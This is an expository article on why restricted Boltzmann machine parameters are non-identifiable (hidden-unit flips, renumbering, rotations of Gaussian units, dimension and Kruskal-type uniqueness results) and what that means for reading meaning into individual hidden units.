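# Non-identifiable parameters in Boltzmann machines and the meaning of individual hidden units

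## Boltzmann machines, hidden units and what a stable meaning would require

A Boltzmann machine is a network of on/off units with symmetric connections, in which each unit switches on or off at random with a probability that depends on its neighbours' states. Over a long run, the network visits each joint state with a fixed frequency, which defines a probability distribution. The states of the visible units represent data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image. The other units are hidden. They don't appear in the data, but they let the network model patterns among the visible units. Researchers often interpret a hidden unit as a feature of the data, such as a pen stroke. However, different connection strengths can give the same distribution over the visible units while the hidden units respond to different things. Statisticians therefore call the connection strengths non-identifiable.

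Hidden units have been interpreted as features since the learning rule was introduced. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) took a unit's state to mean that the system currently accepts or rejects some elementary hypothesis about its domain. They also explained why a network needs hidden units. For example, if the data always contain an even number of ones among three visible units, pairwise connections among the three cannot enforce that rule, but a hidden unit can help enforce it. In *Boltzmann machine*, Hinton (2007) described hidden units as latent variables, or features, that capture what direct connections between visible units miss.

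### The restricted machine and its marginal distribution

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has connections only between visible and hidden units, none within either group. Write v for the states of the n visible units and h for the states of the k hidden units, all 0 or 1. The parameters are a k × n matrix of weights W, visible biases b and hidden biases c; Wᵢ is the row of weights that belongs to hidden unit i. Cueto, Morton and Sturmfels (2009), in *Geometry of the Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, give each joint state the unnormalised probability

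exp(h·Wv + b·v + c·h),

and division by Z, the sum of this quantity over all joint states, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Data show only v, so the distribution that matters is the marginal one, which comes from summing over all 2ᵏ hidden states. The exponent equals b·v + Σᵢ hᵢ(cᵢ + Wᵢ·v). No term in it contains two hidden units, so the big sum splits into a product of k small sums, each with two terms: hᵢ = 0 contributes 1, and hᵢ = 1 contributes exp(cᵢ + Wᵢ·v). Hence

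p(v) = (1/Z) exp(b·v) ∏ᵢ (1 + exp(cᵢ + Wᵢ·v)).

Each hidden unit multiplies the probability of a visible state v by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum of softplus terms, log(1 + exp(t)). Montúfar (2018), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, points out that the log-probability is therefore, up to a constant, the output of a feedforward network with one hidden layer. Because the factors are separate, hidden unit i is on with probability σ(cᵢ + Wᵢ·v) given v, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), regardless of the other hidden units' states.

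Physicists usually let units take the values −1 and +1 instead. With x for the visible state, the two terms for hidden unit i are then exp(−t) and exp(t), where t = cᵢ + Wᵢ·x. They add up to 2cosh(t), and the marginal is

p(x) = (1/Z) exp(b·x) ∏ᵢ 2cosh(cᵢ + Wᵢ·x).

Converting from 0/1 units to ±1 units divides every weight by four and changes each bias to half its old value plus a quarter of the sum of the old weights on that unit. A unit's weights keep their signs and relative sizes, but a bias of zero in one convention is generally not zero in the other. The cosh form also shows that reversing the signs of a hidden unit's bias and all its weights leaves the distribution over the visible units unchanged, because cosh(t) = cosh(−t).

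The example used below is a small machine with two visible units and one hidden unit, with 0/1 states, both weights equal to 2, hidden bias −3 and visible biases 0. The formula gives probability 0.140 to the state with both visible units off, 0.182 to each state with exactly one on, and 0.496 to the state with both on. Each visible unit is on 67.8% of the time. If the two were independent, both would be on only 45.9% of the time, and the hidden unit accounts for the difference between that and 49.6%.

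### Reading a feature off a hidden unit

People use three kinds of evidence about what a hidden unit means. The most common is the weight vector Wᵢ. In image models they draw it as a picture, with one weight per pixel, and call it the unit's receptive field. *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, a page from the University of Toronto's computer science department, does this for a model of handwritten 2s. Although every hidden unit connects to every pixel, most of the pictures show a local feature, and adding up a subset of them can reconstruct any 2. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, recommends such displays but warns that they can badly mislead when different units appear on different scales. The guide also notes that unless the visible biases start at values that match how often each pixel is on, the hidden units supply those base rates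 early in training, and their weights then partly reflect the base rates rather than features.

A second kind of evidence is the set of inputs that switch the unit on. These inputs may not match the picture of the weights, because a large weight on a pixel that is always off in the data has no effect. Hinton observes that rarely active units are typically easier to interpret than units that are on about half the time.

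One can also clamp the unit, that is, force it on or off, and watch the visible units. If the other hidden units are held fixed, switching on unit i changes the log-odds of visible unit j by exactly Wᵢⱼ. If they are free, they change too, and the total effect may not equal the weight. *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson, 2019) describes a practical use for the idea, in which RBMs trained on protein sequences learn motifs related to structure and function that researchers can recombine to generate artificial sequences.

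In the small machine, all the evidence suggests that the hidden unit detects when both visible units are on. Its weights are equal and positive. It is on with probability 0.73 when both visible units are on, 0.27 when only one is, and 0.05 when neither is. Clamping it on raises each visible unit's probability of being on from 0.50 to 0.88.

### Senses of identifiability

The question of identifiability is whether the parameters could be determined if the distribution of the observed variables were known exactly. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, note that this question is separate from statistical inference and comes before it, because nobody can consistently estimate a parameter that the exact distribution does not determine.

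Parameters are *strictly identifiable* when any two different settings give different distributions. An RBM with no hidden units has strictly identifiable parameters because its visible units are independent binary variables, and each bias bⱼ must equal log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)), where pⱼ is the probability that unit j is on.

A machine with two or more hidden units cannot meet that standard, if only because the units can be renumbered. Swapping the first two rows of W and the first two hidden biases only reorders the factors of the product in the marginal formula, so the distribution stays the same. Parameters are *identifiable up to symmetry* when the distribution determines them except for a listed set of changes like this one. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses, Polytomous Attributes* (2025) defines an equivalence relation that treats settings as the same if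 they differ only by renumbering. Few statisticians worry about renumbering. Allman and colleagues treat identifiability up to renumbering as a type of strict identifiability, though they warn that renumbering may cause serious trouble in Bayesian work, and *Latent tree models* (2017) says it is not a serious problem in practice.

*Generic identifiability* allows exceptions, provided they fill no volume in parameter space. Suppose we measure a number w and the product wc. Dividing the product by w gives c, except when w = 0, and then every c fits. RBMs have a similar exception. As Montúfar notes, when all of a hidden unit's weights are zero, its bias makes no difference to the distribution. Allman and colleagues argue that generic identifiability is generally enough for data analysis, since parameters drawn at random will almost never land on an exception. That is fair as a rule, but the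 exceptions can be of interest. Gu (2022), in *Blessing of Dependence*, studied models with several binary latent variables, each with exactly two observed indicators, and found that identifiability fails exactly when the latent variables are independent, which is a hypothesis a researcher might well want to consider. Usage also varies. *Latent tree models* calls a model generically identifiable even if several parameter settings fit a typical distribution, as long as their number is finite.

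*Local identifiability* requires a parameter value to be unique only among nearby values. If we know only that θ² = 9, then θ may be 3 or −3, but it is locally identifiable because no other value near 3 fits. Local identifiability fails when the alternatives form a continuum, as when we know only the sum a + b and want to find a and b. Gu regards this failure as ruinous for inference, because infinitely many alternatives then lie arbitrarily close to the true values.

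The small machine fails in this way. It has five parameters (two weights and three biases) but only three free numbers to fit, because the four probabilities must add up to one. One of the many alternative parameter settings has weights 20 and 0.735, hidden bias −10 and visible biases −9.735 and 0.265. All four probabilities agree with the original ones to within 0.0001, and small adjustments to the parameters make the agreement exact. But the hidden unit now almost always has the same state as the first visible unit, whatever the state of the second.

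Weights are more constrained in larger machines than in this example, because the number of visible states grows as 2ⁿ while the number of parameters is only nk + n + k. Some theorems give conditions under which the weights are nearly unique. However, having fewer parameters than free probabilities does not guarantee this. Allman and colleagues cite a model by Goodman with three latent classes and four binary observed variables. It has 14 parameters and 15 free probabilities, but the distributions it can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so a continuum of parameter settings can give the same distribution.

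### The argument from non-identifiability

The argument under examination starts from the premise that data bear on a Boltzmann machine only through the distribution over its visible units. If several settings of the weights give the same distribution, the data support them equally, and no amount of further data would distinguish them. If the hidden units respond to different things in different settings, then the claim that some unit has found a feature of the data depends on an arbitrary choice among those settings. The conclusion is that no single setting's hidden units can be said to reveal the data's features.

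This is a serious argument, and it holds for the small machine. One analyst reports a hidden unit that detects "both on", and another reports one that copies the first visible unit. Each describes their own hidden unit correctly, and the data don't support one description over the other.

It also holds in a larger and better-known case, where the hidden units take real values with a quadratic energy, so that each is Gaussian given the visible state. Summing them out leaves only pairwise couplings between visible units. Tubiana and colleagues (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, write the coupling between visible units i and j as the sum, over hidden units, of the product of their two weights. Suppose that one hidden unit has weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and another (0, 0, 1, 1), with no hidden biases. Units with weights (1, 1, 1, 1)/√2 and (1,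 1, −1, −1)/√2 give the same couplings. The original units each represent one pair of visible units, while the new ones represent the total and the contrast between the pairs. Any rotation of the weight vectors preserves the couplings, and Tubiana and colleagues conclude that the weights of such units cannot be interpreted separately from each other. They add that other kinds of hidden unit generally remove this freedom. Nonlinear units also produce interactions among three or more visible units, and a rotation that preserves the pairwise couplings will usually change those interactions.

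Much of the statistical literature shares the worry behind the argument. Gu considers unique parameters paramount for valid interpretation when latent variables represent diseases or a pupil's skills. But the argument might fail in two ways. First, several parameter settings may fit the data without their units differing in any way that matters, most plainly when the units are only renumbered. Second, "this unit reveals a feature of the data" is a stronger claim than "this unit does such-and-such in this machine". An epidemiologist looking for a pathogen needs the stronger claim, but the weaker one is often enough for an engineer who wants to predict what a given network will do next.

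The engineer's case is now the common one, because most attempts to interpret hidden units concern deep networks. A neuron in such a network is a hidden unit whose value is a fixed nonlinear function of a weighted sum of earlier values. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in the space of neuron activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite those activations as sums of a few learned directions. They then interpret these directions instead of the neurons.

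### Three tests of a stable meaning

"Stable" can mean several things here, and a unit may be stable in one sense and not in another.

An interpretation of a hidden unit passes the invariance test if it still holds after every change of weights that preserves the distribution or, for a deep network, the function from inputs to outputs. The argument refers to this test, which can be settled mathematically without a training run. Renumbering the units doesn't affect an interpretation that depends on a unit's weights rather than its number. The interpretation "both on" fails because an equivalent machine has no unit with that meaning.

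The retraining test checks whether the unit reappears when the model is retrained from other random starting points or on a fresh sample. A unit can do better on this test than on the invariance test, because training can favour some equivalent parameter settings over others. Hinton reports in his guide that penalising the absolute size of the weights often leads to strongly localised receptive fields in image models, and such a penalty may favour the same setting every time.

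Retraining a Boltzmann machine can change what its hidden units represent, and sometimes how well the model fits. Ackley and colleagues trained a network in which two groups of four visible units had to communicate through two hidden units. Exactly one unit was on in each group, always the matching one, so each of the four possible messages needed its own on/off code. (The visible units within a group were connected, so this was not an RBM.) All 250 runs found a best solution, but there are 24 ways to assign four codes to four messages, and nothing in the data favours any of them. Three different solutions remain even after ignoring differences that come only from renumbering the hidden units or swapping their on and off states. A hidden unit that separates messages 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 in one run may therefore separate 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 in the next. In a larger version with eight messages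 and three hidden units, 16 of 20 runs found all eight codes, and the other four found only seven and so fitted less well.

The prediction test checks whether, within one fixed model, the reading predicts when the unit will fire on new inputs and what will happen when someone clamps it. The reading has to be a short description that could turn out wrong. This rules out the formula σ(cᵢ + Wᵢ·v), which gives the firing probability exactly but only restates the unit. A unit can do very well on this test and still fail on invariance. In the rival version of the small machine, "the first visible unit is on" predicts the hidden unit's state with fewer than one error in ten thousand, even though another machine with the same distribution has no unit that fits that description.

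## Changes to the hidden units that leave the distribution exactly the same

Applying the invariance test requires knowing which weight changes preserve the distribution. In every RBM with binary hidden units, these include renumbering the hidden units and flipping a hidden unit, which exchanges its on and off states.

### Flipping a hidden unit

The flip rests on the identity 1 + eˣ = eˣ(1 + e⁻ˣ). Hidden unit i contributes the factor 1 + exp(cᵢ + Wᵢ·v) to the unnormalised probability of v, and by the identity this equals

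exp(cᵢ) · exp(Wᵢ·v) · (1 + exp(−cᵢ − Wᵢ·v)).

Replacing (Wᵢ, cᵢ) by (−Wᵢ, −cᵢ) and b by b + Wᵢ leaves every p(v) unchanged. Summing over the states 0 and 1 of hidden unit i gives the factor 1 + exp(cᵢ + Wᵢ·v), which equals exp(cᵢ) exp(Wᵢ·v) [1 + exp(−cᵢ − Wᵢ·v)]. The bracket is the factor for a hidden unit with weights −Wᵢ and bias −cᵢ. Adding Wᵢ to b in the visible-bias term exp(b·v) accounts for exp(Wᵢ·v), and exp(cᵢ) cancels in the normalisation because it is the same for every v.

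If a machine with three visible units and one hidden unit has W = (2, 1, −1), c = −1 and b = 0, the flipped machine has W = (−2, −1, 1), c = 1 and b = (2, 1, −1).

| Visible state | Unnormalised, original | Unnormalised, flipped | Probability, both | Hidden unit on, original | Hidden unit on, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1.368 | 3.718 | 0.058 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 001 | 1.135 | 3.086 | 0.048 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
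| 010 | 2.000 | 5.437 | 0.084 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 011 | 1.368 | 3.718 | 0.058 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.718 | 10.107 | 0.157 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 101 | 2.000 | 5.437 | 0.084 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 110 | 8.389 | 22.804 | 0.354 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 111 | 3.718 | 10.107 | 0.157 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Every unnormalised probability grows by the same factor, e ≈ 2.718, and so does their sum Z.

Cueto and colleagues prove that a machine with one hidden unit is a mixture of two groups of visible states, with the visible units independent within each group. In the original machine, 66% of states come from the group in which the hidden unit is on, and there the visible units are on with probabilities 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27. In the other 34%, the hidden unit is off and each visible unit is on half the time. The flip swaps the labels "on" and "off" but leaves both groups and their sizes unchanged.

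Flipping a 0/1 hidden unit requires a change to the visible biases b because the unit affects the visible units only when it is on. After the flip, the off state must have the effect that the on state had before, and the visible biases have to supply it. A ±1 unit acts in both states, so b can stay the same. *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines* (Melchior, Fischer and Wiskott, 2013) covers both cases by subtracting an offset from each unit's state. An offset of 0 gives the usual 0/1 unit, and an offset of ½ gives states of −½ and ½, for which b again needs no change.

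### How many equivalent settings there are, and what they share

With k hidden units there are k! orderings and 2ᵏ combinations of flips, so each distribution has at least 2ᵏ·k! parameter settings. That is about 3.7 billion for ten hidden units and about 10¹⁸⁸ for the University of Toronto's model of handwritten 2s, which has 100. This count holds if every hidden unit has some nonzero weight and no two are identical or flipped copies of each other. Special weights can add further equivalent settings, as in an example from *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* (2018) where two hidden units cancel each other out completely.

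The 3.7 billion settings all contain the same ten units, listed in different orders and with different names for their two states. A flip turns a unit that detects A into one that detects the absence of A. Both units divide the inputs at the same boundary, cᵢ + Wᵢ·v = 0, and clamping the flipped unit on has the same effect as clamping the original off. In both machines in the example above, the first two visible units push the hidden unit toward one state and the third pushes it toward the other.

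Some descriptions do depend on the labels. A unit that is on 5% of the time is on 95% of the time after a flip, so Hinton's remark that rarely active units are easier to interpret makes sense only after we choose which state to call "on". Visible biases are easier to misread, because they give the log-odds of each visible unit when all the hidden units are off, and a flip changes what "off" means. In the example, the flip changes them from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, −1), although the data are the same.

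Sometimes the aim is to recover the label itself. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) uses an RBM to combine the predictions of several classifiers when the correct answers are unknown. The predictions are the visible units, and a single hidden unit stands for the true label. The parameters are identifiable up to one flip, so the predictions can be used to sort the cases into two groups but not to tell which group is which. The paper resolves this by assuming that the classifiers do better than guessing on average and comparing the result with a majority vote. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025), which uses models with several layers of binary hidden variables, requires the weights from each hidden variable to have a positive sum. In the example, that rule would select the original machine, whose weights add up to 2, over the flipped one. The rule is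 less dependable for a unit whose weights nearly cancel, because a slightly different sample could reverse the sign of the sum.

Equivalent settings can still behave differently during training. Melchior and colleagues point out that flipping some units, taking an ordinary gradient step and flipping them back gives a different result from taking the step directly. The flips can include visible units, and flipping all of those turns a model of images into a model of their negatives. RBMs trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, fit better than RBMs trained on the negatives, even though any model of one converts exactly into an equally good model of the other. Subtracting each unit's mean from its state removes this dependence. It also improved the fit, giving an average log-likelihood of −76 on test images with 500 hidden units, against −84 reported for carefully trained ordinary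 RBMs. Training may therefore favour one labelling of a unit's states over the other, even though both can give the same distribution.

### Rotating Gaussian hidden units

Now let each hidden unit take any real value, with a term −hᵢ²/2 in the exponent and, for simplicity, no hidden bias. Given v, unit i has a Gaussian distribution with mean Wᵢ·v. Integrating over the hidden values gives

p(v) = (1/Z) exp(b·v + ½|Wv|²) = (1/Z) exp(b·v + ½vᵀWᵀWv).

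The distribution over the visible units depends on the weights only through WᵀW, the n × n matrix of couplings between visible units. If U is any rotation or reflection of the k hidden coordinates, then UᵀU is the identity matrix and (UW)ᵀ(UW) = WᵀW. Replacing W with UW therefore leaves the distribution the same but changes the hidden means from Wv to UWv. A rotation of ten hidden units has 45 free angles.

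Rotating the hidden units with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) by any angle θ, not just the 45° used in the previous section, leaves the distribution unchanged. As θ goes from 0° to 90°, the first unit's weights, (cos θ, cos θ, sin θ, sin θ), shift gradually from the first pair of visible units to the second.

Aarts, Lucini and Park (2023), in *Scalar field restricted Boltzmann machine as an ultraviolet regulator*, solve for the weights explicitly when the visible units are Gaussian too. The weight matrix is triangular in one of their solutions and symmetric in another. Suppose there are two units in each layer and WᵀW has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. The triangular solution gives the hidden units weights of (1.41, 0.71) and (0, 1.22), and the symmetric one gives (1.37, 0.37) and (0.37, 1.37). An analyst with the triangular solution would report that one hidden unit is not connected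 to the first visible unit, but the symmetric solution has no such unit.

Training does not select a particular rotation of the hidden layer either. In the learning equations of Aarts and colleagues, the term that drives learning does not depend on this rotation, and learning stops once the visible distribution is right. Rotating the starting weights applies the same rotation to the weights throughout training. Gaussian hidden units therefore fail the retraining test as well as the invariance test.

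Rotating the hidden representations of the inputs does not change the angle between any two of them. Welling, Rosen-Zvi and Hinton, in *Exponential Family Harmoniums with an Application to Information Retrieval*, used these angles to find similar documents, with words as visible units and Gaussian hidden units as topics. Shifting the hidden representations also leaves their model's distribution unchanged, but it does change the angles, so they fixed the shift by centring the representations. They then aligned the axes with the main directions of variation. This convention is reasonable, but other axes would give the same distribution over words, so an interpretation of a single axis partly describes the convention.

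Factor analysts had this problem long before RBMs. Factor analysis explains many measurements, such as pupils' answers to exam questions, by a few hidden factors, and Cueto and colleagues describe the RBM as its binary counterpart. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that all rotations of Gaussian factors fit equally well. Psychologists kept rotating their factors, usually with a method called Varimax, and repeatedly found that this made the factors easier to interpret. Textbooks report both the theorem and the practice, although the theorem implies that individual rotated factors cannot estimate anything meaningful if the factors are Gaussian. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) argues that the practice was sound because the factors were not Gaussian.

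### Why other hidden units stop the rotation

Rohe and Zeng rely on Maxwell's theorem that if several variables are independent and their joint distribution is unchanged by every rotation, they must be Gaussian. The theorem also applies to RBMs. Bulso and Roudi (2021), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, write the log-probability of a visible state as b·v + K(Wv), up to a constant. Here K(q) is the logarithm of the average of exp(q·h), where h follows the distribution that the hidden units would have with no connections and no visible biases. If every rotation U leaves that distribution unchanged, then K(UWv) = K(Wv), so rotating the weights doesn't change the distribution of visible states. Among independent hidden units, only Gaussian ones with equal variances meet this condition. Without independence, the hidden units need not be Gaussian. The model in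 *Gaussian-Spherical Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2019) has a continuous symmetry without Gaussian hidden units because it confines the hidden values jointly to a sphere.

Bulso and Roudi then expand K into effective couplings among pairs of visible units, triples, and so on. Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that a function like K cannot be a polynomial of degree higher than two. For general weights, an RBM therefore has either only pairwise couplings, which is the Gaussian case, or couplings of every order.

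With binary hidden units, rotating the weights changes the distribution because of the higher-order couplings. For a ±1 hidden unit with small input t, log 2cosh(t) is approximately log 2 + t²/2 − t⁴/12. The t² terms sum over the hidden units to |Wx|², which a rotation preserves, but the sum of the fourth powers changes. Take the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) again, with ±1 units in both layers and no biases. All four visible units are +1 with probability 15.6%. Rotating the weights by 45° lowers this probability to 11.2% and introduces a four-way coupling of −0.24 among the visible units. With Gaussian hidden units, the probability is 19.4% both before and after the rotation. *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* (2018) notes that ±1 units permit renumbering but not general rotations, yet it analyses the trained weights through the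 pairwise matrix WᵀW, which is identical for the two binary machines above.

Higher-order couplings involve three or more visible units. The small machine in the previous section had only two, so its hidden unit produced a single effective coupling of 0.735 and no higher-order couplings that could have narrowed down the weights.

Exponential hidden units, whose typical value grows exponentially with their input, give an even simpler example. When such a unit has zero bias, its contribution to the coupling among any group of visible units is the product of eʷ − 1 over the group, where w is its weight to each visible unit. Suppose one machine has a hidden unit with a weight of 0.69 to each of three visible units, and a second hidden unit that is disconnected. Another machine has two identical hidden units, each with weights of 0.53 to the three visible units. The pairwise couplings are all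 1 in both machines, but the three-way coupling is 1 in the first and 0.71 in the second, so the visible states occur with different frequencies in the two machines.

A ReLU hidden unit is a Gaussian one that cannot go below zero. According to Bulso and Roudi, this cut-off adds a correction to the Gaussian pairwise coupling and also produces higher-order couplings. If the unit's input is always well above the threshold, it behaves almost like a Gaussian unit and can be rotated almost as freely. ReLU and exponential units cannot be flipped, because they have a lowest value but no highest value to exchange it with, which leaves only the k! renumberings.

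Varimax uses the same kind of information, because it chooses the rotation that makes the fourth powers of the factor values as large as possible. Rohe and Zeng prove that it recovers independent factors whose distributions have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Any factor that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time has such a distribution, which helps to explain why sparse factors have been useful in practice. Under similar conditions, *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) finds that the axes are identifiable up to reordering and changes of sign. For k factors, there are 2ᵏ·k! such changes, the same number as for binary hidden units. But *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that two Gaussian factors are enough to break identifiability, since rotating them together can leave the distribution unchanged.

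The axes then come at least partly from an assumption about the hidden units, and not from the data alone. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) considers models of binary data in which the hidden variables are continuous and may have almost any joint distribution. As the number of observed variables grows, the data determine how the observed variables depend on the hidden ones, but only up to a rotation, because the rotated hidden variables have another of the permitted distributions. Binary data alone are therefore not enough to fix the axes, and choosing independent binary hidden units already rules out most rotations.

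The choice of hidden unit type can at least be judged by how well the model fits. Bulso and Roudi trained RBMs with four types of hidden unit on 60,000 MNIST images, using between 50 and 1,200 hidden units. Gaussian units fitted best up to about 400 hidden units, though adding more than 100 barely improved their fit. Exponential units fitted best in larger machines. At 1,200, ReLU and exponential units had overtaken Gaussian ones on an approximate measure of fit, but binary units had not. Pairwise structure thus accounts for much of what these models learn about the digits, but it does not determine which rotation is right. In machines with 400 or more hidden units, the non-Gaussian types learned pairwise couplings that were roughly proportional to one another, but their three-way couplings showed no clear relation. Bulso and Roudi suggest that this is partly because estimates of higher-order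 couplings are noisier. Higher-order couplings also shrink quickly when the weights are small, so even binary units can have nearly the same rotation freedom.

A hidden unit can keep its meaning even when a continuum of parameter settings gives the same distribution. For example, Tubiana and colleagues give real-valued hidden units an adjustable stiffness γ, so that the exponent contains −γh²/2. Doubling a unit's weights and bias while quadrupling its γ leaves the visible distribution unchanged. This halves the unit's average response to each input but keeps the responses in the same order. Rotation is harmful because it mixes the units with one another. Gaussian units allow a continuum of these mixtures, so no single unit has a meaning of its own. Binary units generally allow only a finite set of relabellings, which preserve what each unit distinguishes.

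## When the weights are otherwise unique, and when they are not

Flips and renumbering give every RBM with k binary hidden units at least 2ᵏ·k! equivalent settings, but all of these contain the same units. The argument from non-identifiability applies only when equivalent settings contain different units, as in the small machine with two visible units. Whether a larger machine has such settings depends mostly on how many visible and hidden units it has, and partly on its weights.

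### Counting parameters

An RBM with n visible and k hidden units has nk + n + k parameters, and a distribution over its visible units has 2ⁿ − 1 free probabilities. If there are more parameters than free probabilities, a continuum of parameter settings gives the same distribution. For example, an RBM with four visible and three hidden units has 19 parameters for 15 free probabilities, so a typical distribution it can represent comes from a family of settings with at least four dimensions.

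With two hidden units instead of three, there are 14 parameters, so the number of solutions can be finite, but is not guaranteed to be. Goodman's latent class model also has 14 parameters and a 15-dimensional space of possible distributions, yet the distributions it can represent fill only 13 dimensions. For RBMs, the question is whether the set of distributions has the expected dimension, which is the smaller of nk + n + k and 2ⁿ − 1.

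Cueto and colleagues conjectured that RBMs always have the expected dimension, and proved it for most sizes. For an RBM with n visible and k hidden units, let U be the smallest power of two that is at least n + 1, and L the largest that is at most n + 1. Their theorem covers k ≤ 2ⁿ/U and k ≥ 2ⁿ/L. For n = 4 these bounds are 2 and 4, so the machine with two hidden units and 14 parameters has dimension 14. Machines of realistic size are far below the lower bound. An RBM for MNIST digits with 784 pixels and 500 hidden units has 393,284 parameters, while a distribution over binary images of that size has about 10²³⁶ free probabilities. The theorem would still apply with 10²³² hidden units.

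The proof considers machines with very large weights. Each hidden unit adds log(1 + exp(t)) to the log-probability of a visible state, where t = cᵢ + Wᵢ·v is its input. When the weights are large, this is close to 0 if t is negative and close to t if t is positive. The log-probabilities are then linear in the parameters, as long as no input changes sign, and the dimension is the rank of a matrix with one row for each visible state, n columns for the visible biases and n + 1 columns for each hidden unit. A hidden unit's columns are zero in the rows where its input is negative. The rank can drop in the limit of infinite weights but cannot rise, so it is enough to find one arrangement of hidden units that makes the columns independent.

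Cueto and colleagues take the arrangement from error-correcting codes. They choose a visible state for each hidden unit, and let the unit be on for that state and for the n states that differ from it in one position. These n + 1 states make the unit's n + 1 columns independent of one another. If any two of the chosen states differ in at least three positions, as they do in codes that correct single errors, the groups of states for different hidden units do not overlap, and the columns of different units are independent too. The smallest example has three visible units and one hidden unit, which is on for 000, 100, 010 and 001. Its four columns are independent on those states, and the three columns for the visible biases are independent on the other four. The rank is 7, which equals 2³ − 1.

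This method leaves a gap between 2ⁿ/U and 2ⁿ/L, and the smallest machine in the gap has four visible and three hidden units. *Dimension of Marginals of Kronecker Product Models* (Montúfar and Morton, 2017) closed the gap by proving that RBMs with binary units always have the expected dimension.

A comparison with latent class models, or mixtures, helps to explain why. These models assign each case to an unobserved class and treat the observed variables as independent within a class. If all the hidden biases of an RBM are very negative, two hidden units are hardly ever on together, and the machine behaves like a mixture of k + 1 classes, one for "all off" and one for each hidden unit. This mixture has (k + 1)n + k parameters, the same number as the RBM, and the RBM's distributions fill at least as many dimensions as the mixture's. Antolini, Montúfar and Oneto (2025) prove bounds of this kind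 for a much wider class of models in *Hadamard Ranks of Algebraic Varieties*.

Catalisano, Geramita and Gimigliano showed in 2011 that mixtures of five or more binary variables always have the expected dimension. Goodman's is the only exception among smaller mixtures. The corresponding RBM, with n = 4 and k = 2, does have the expected dimension. According to a calculation that Cueto and colleagues cite, its distributions satisfy a single polynomial equation of degree 110 in the 16 probabilities, which leaves 14 of the 15 dimensions. The equation could have more than five trillion terms.

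When nk + n + k is at most 2ⁿ − 1, the expected dimension implies that only finitely many parameter settings produce a generic distribution of the machine. Generic weights are then locally identifiable, so any sufficiently small change to them changes the distribution, which is not the case with Gaussian hidden units.

However, the dimension does not determine how many parameter settings give the same distribution. The function θ³ − 3θ maps a line to a line, so no dimension is lost, but it equals 1 at three different values of θ (about −1.53, −0.35 and 1.88). Allman and colleagues make the same point about latent class models, where a distribution could come from more settings than renumbering the classes accounts for. An RBM might likewise have two settings with entirely different hidden units, which would be enough for the argument from non-identifiability.

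### From finitely many settings to one

A machine with one hidden unit, ±1 states and no biases shows what else the data must provide for the weights to be unique. If wⱼ is the weight between the hidden unit and visible unit j, then visible unit j has mean tanh(wⱼ) or −tanh(wⱼ), depending on the hidden unit's state. The visible units are independent given that state, so the correlation between visible units i and j is tanh(wᵢ)·tanh(wⱼ).

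If there are only two visible units, this correlation is all that can be learned from the data. *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* uses this case as an example of weights that the distribution does not determine. Weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0.70) both give a correlation of 0.58. But when the first visible unit is +1 and the second is −1, the hidden unit is on half the time with weights (1, 1) and 93% of the time with weights (2, 0.70).

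A third visible unit removes the ambiguity. If its weight is 1 in both machines, its correlations with the first two visible units are 0.58 and 0.58 in one machine, but 0.73 and 0.46 in the other. More generally, if r₁₂ is the correlation between visible units 1 and 2, and so on, then

r₁₂·r₁₃ / r₂₃ = tanh²(w₁).

The other two weights follow in the same way. If no weight is zero, the three correlations determine all three weights except for the flip, which reverses all their signs.

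For machines with more hidden units, the corresponding result comes from the theory of latent class models. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved a uniqueness theorem for three-way tables, which applies to models with three observed variables and R classes. Each variable has a matrix whose columns are its distributions in the R classes. The Kruskal rank of this matrix is the largest number j such that every set of j columns is linearly independent. If the three Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2R + 2, the joint distribution determines the classes up to renumbering.

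Two observed variables are generally not enough to determine the hidden classes. Their joint distribution is a matrix, and a matrix usually factors in infinitely many ways, which is also why Gaussian hidden units can be rotated. A third variable gives one such matrix for each of its values. The same classes have to account for all these matrices, and normally only one set of classes can.

Allman and colleagues extended the result to more variables by combining them into three groups and treating each group as a single variable with many states. Statisticians had used mixtures of binary variables for decades, for instance to identify bacteria, though they knew that the parameters are not strictly identifiable, even up to renumbering. Using the extended result, Allman and colleagues proved that the parameters are generically identifiable if there are enough variables, and that the number needed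 grows only logarithmically with the number of classes.

Oneto and Vannieuwenhoven (2023) apply the theorem to RBMs in *Hadamard–Hitchcock decompositions*. A Hitchcock decomposition writes a table of probabilities as a sum of product distributions, as in a mixture model. A Hadamard product multiplies tables entry by entry. An RBM combines the two, because its marginal distribution is a product of factors, one for each hidden unit, and each factor is a sum of two terms. Multiplying out the product gives a mixture with R = 2ᵏ classes, one for each joint state of the k hidden units.

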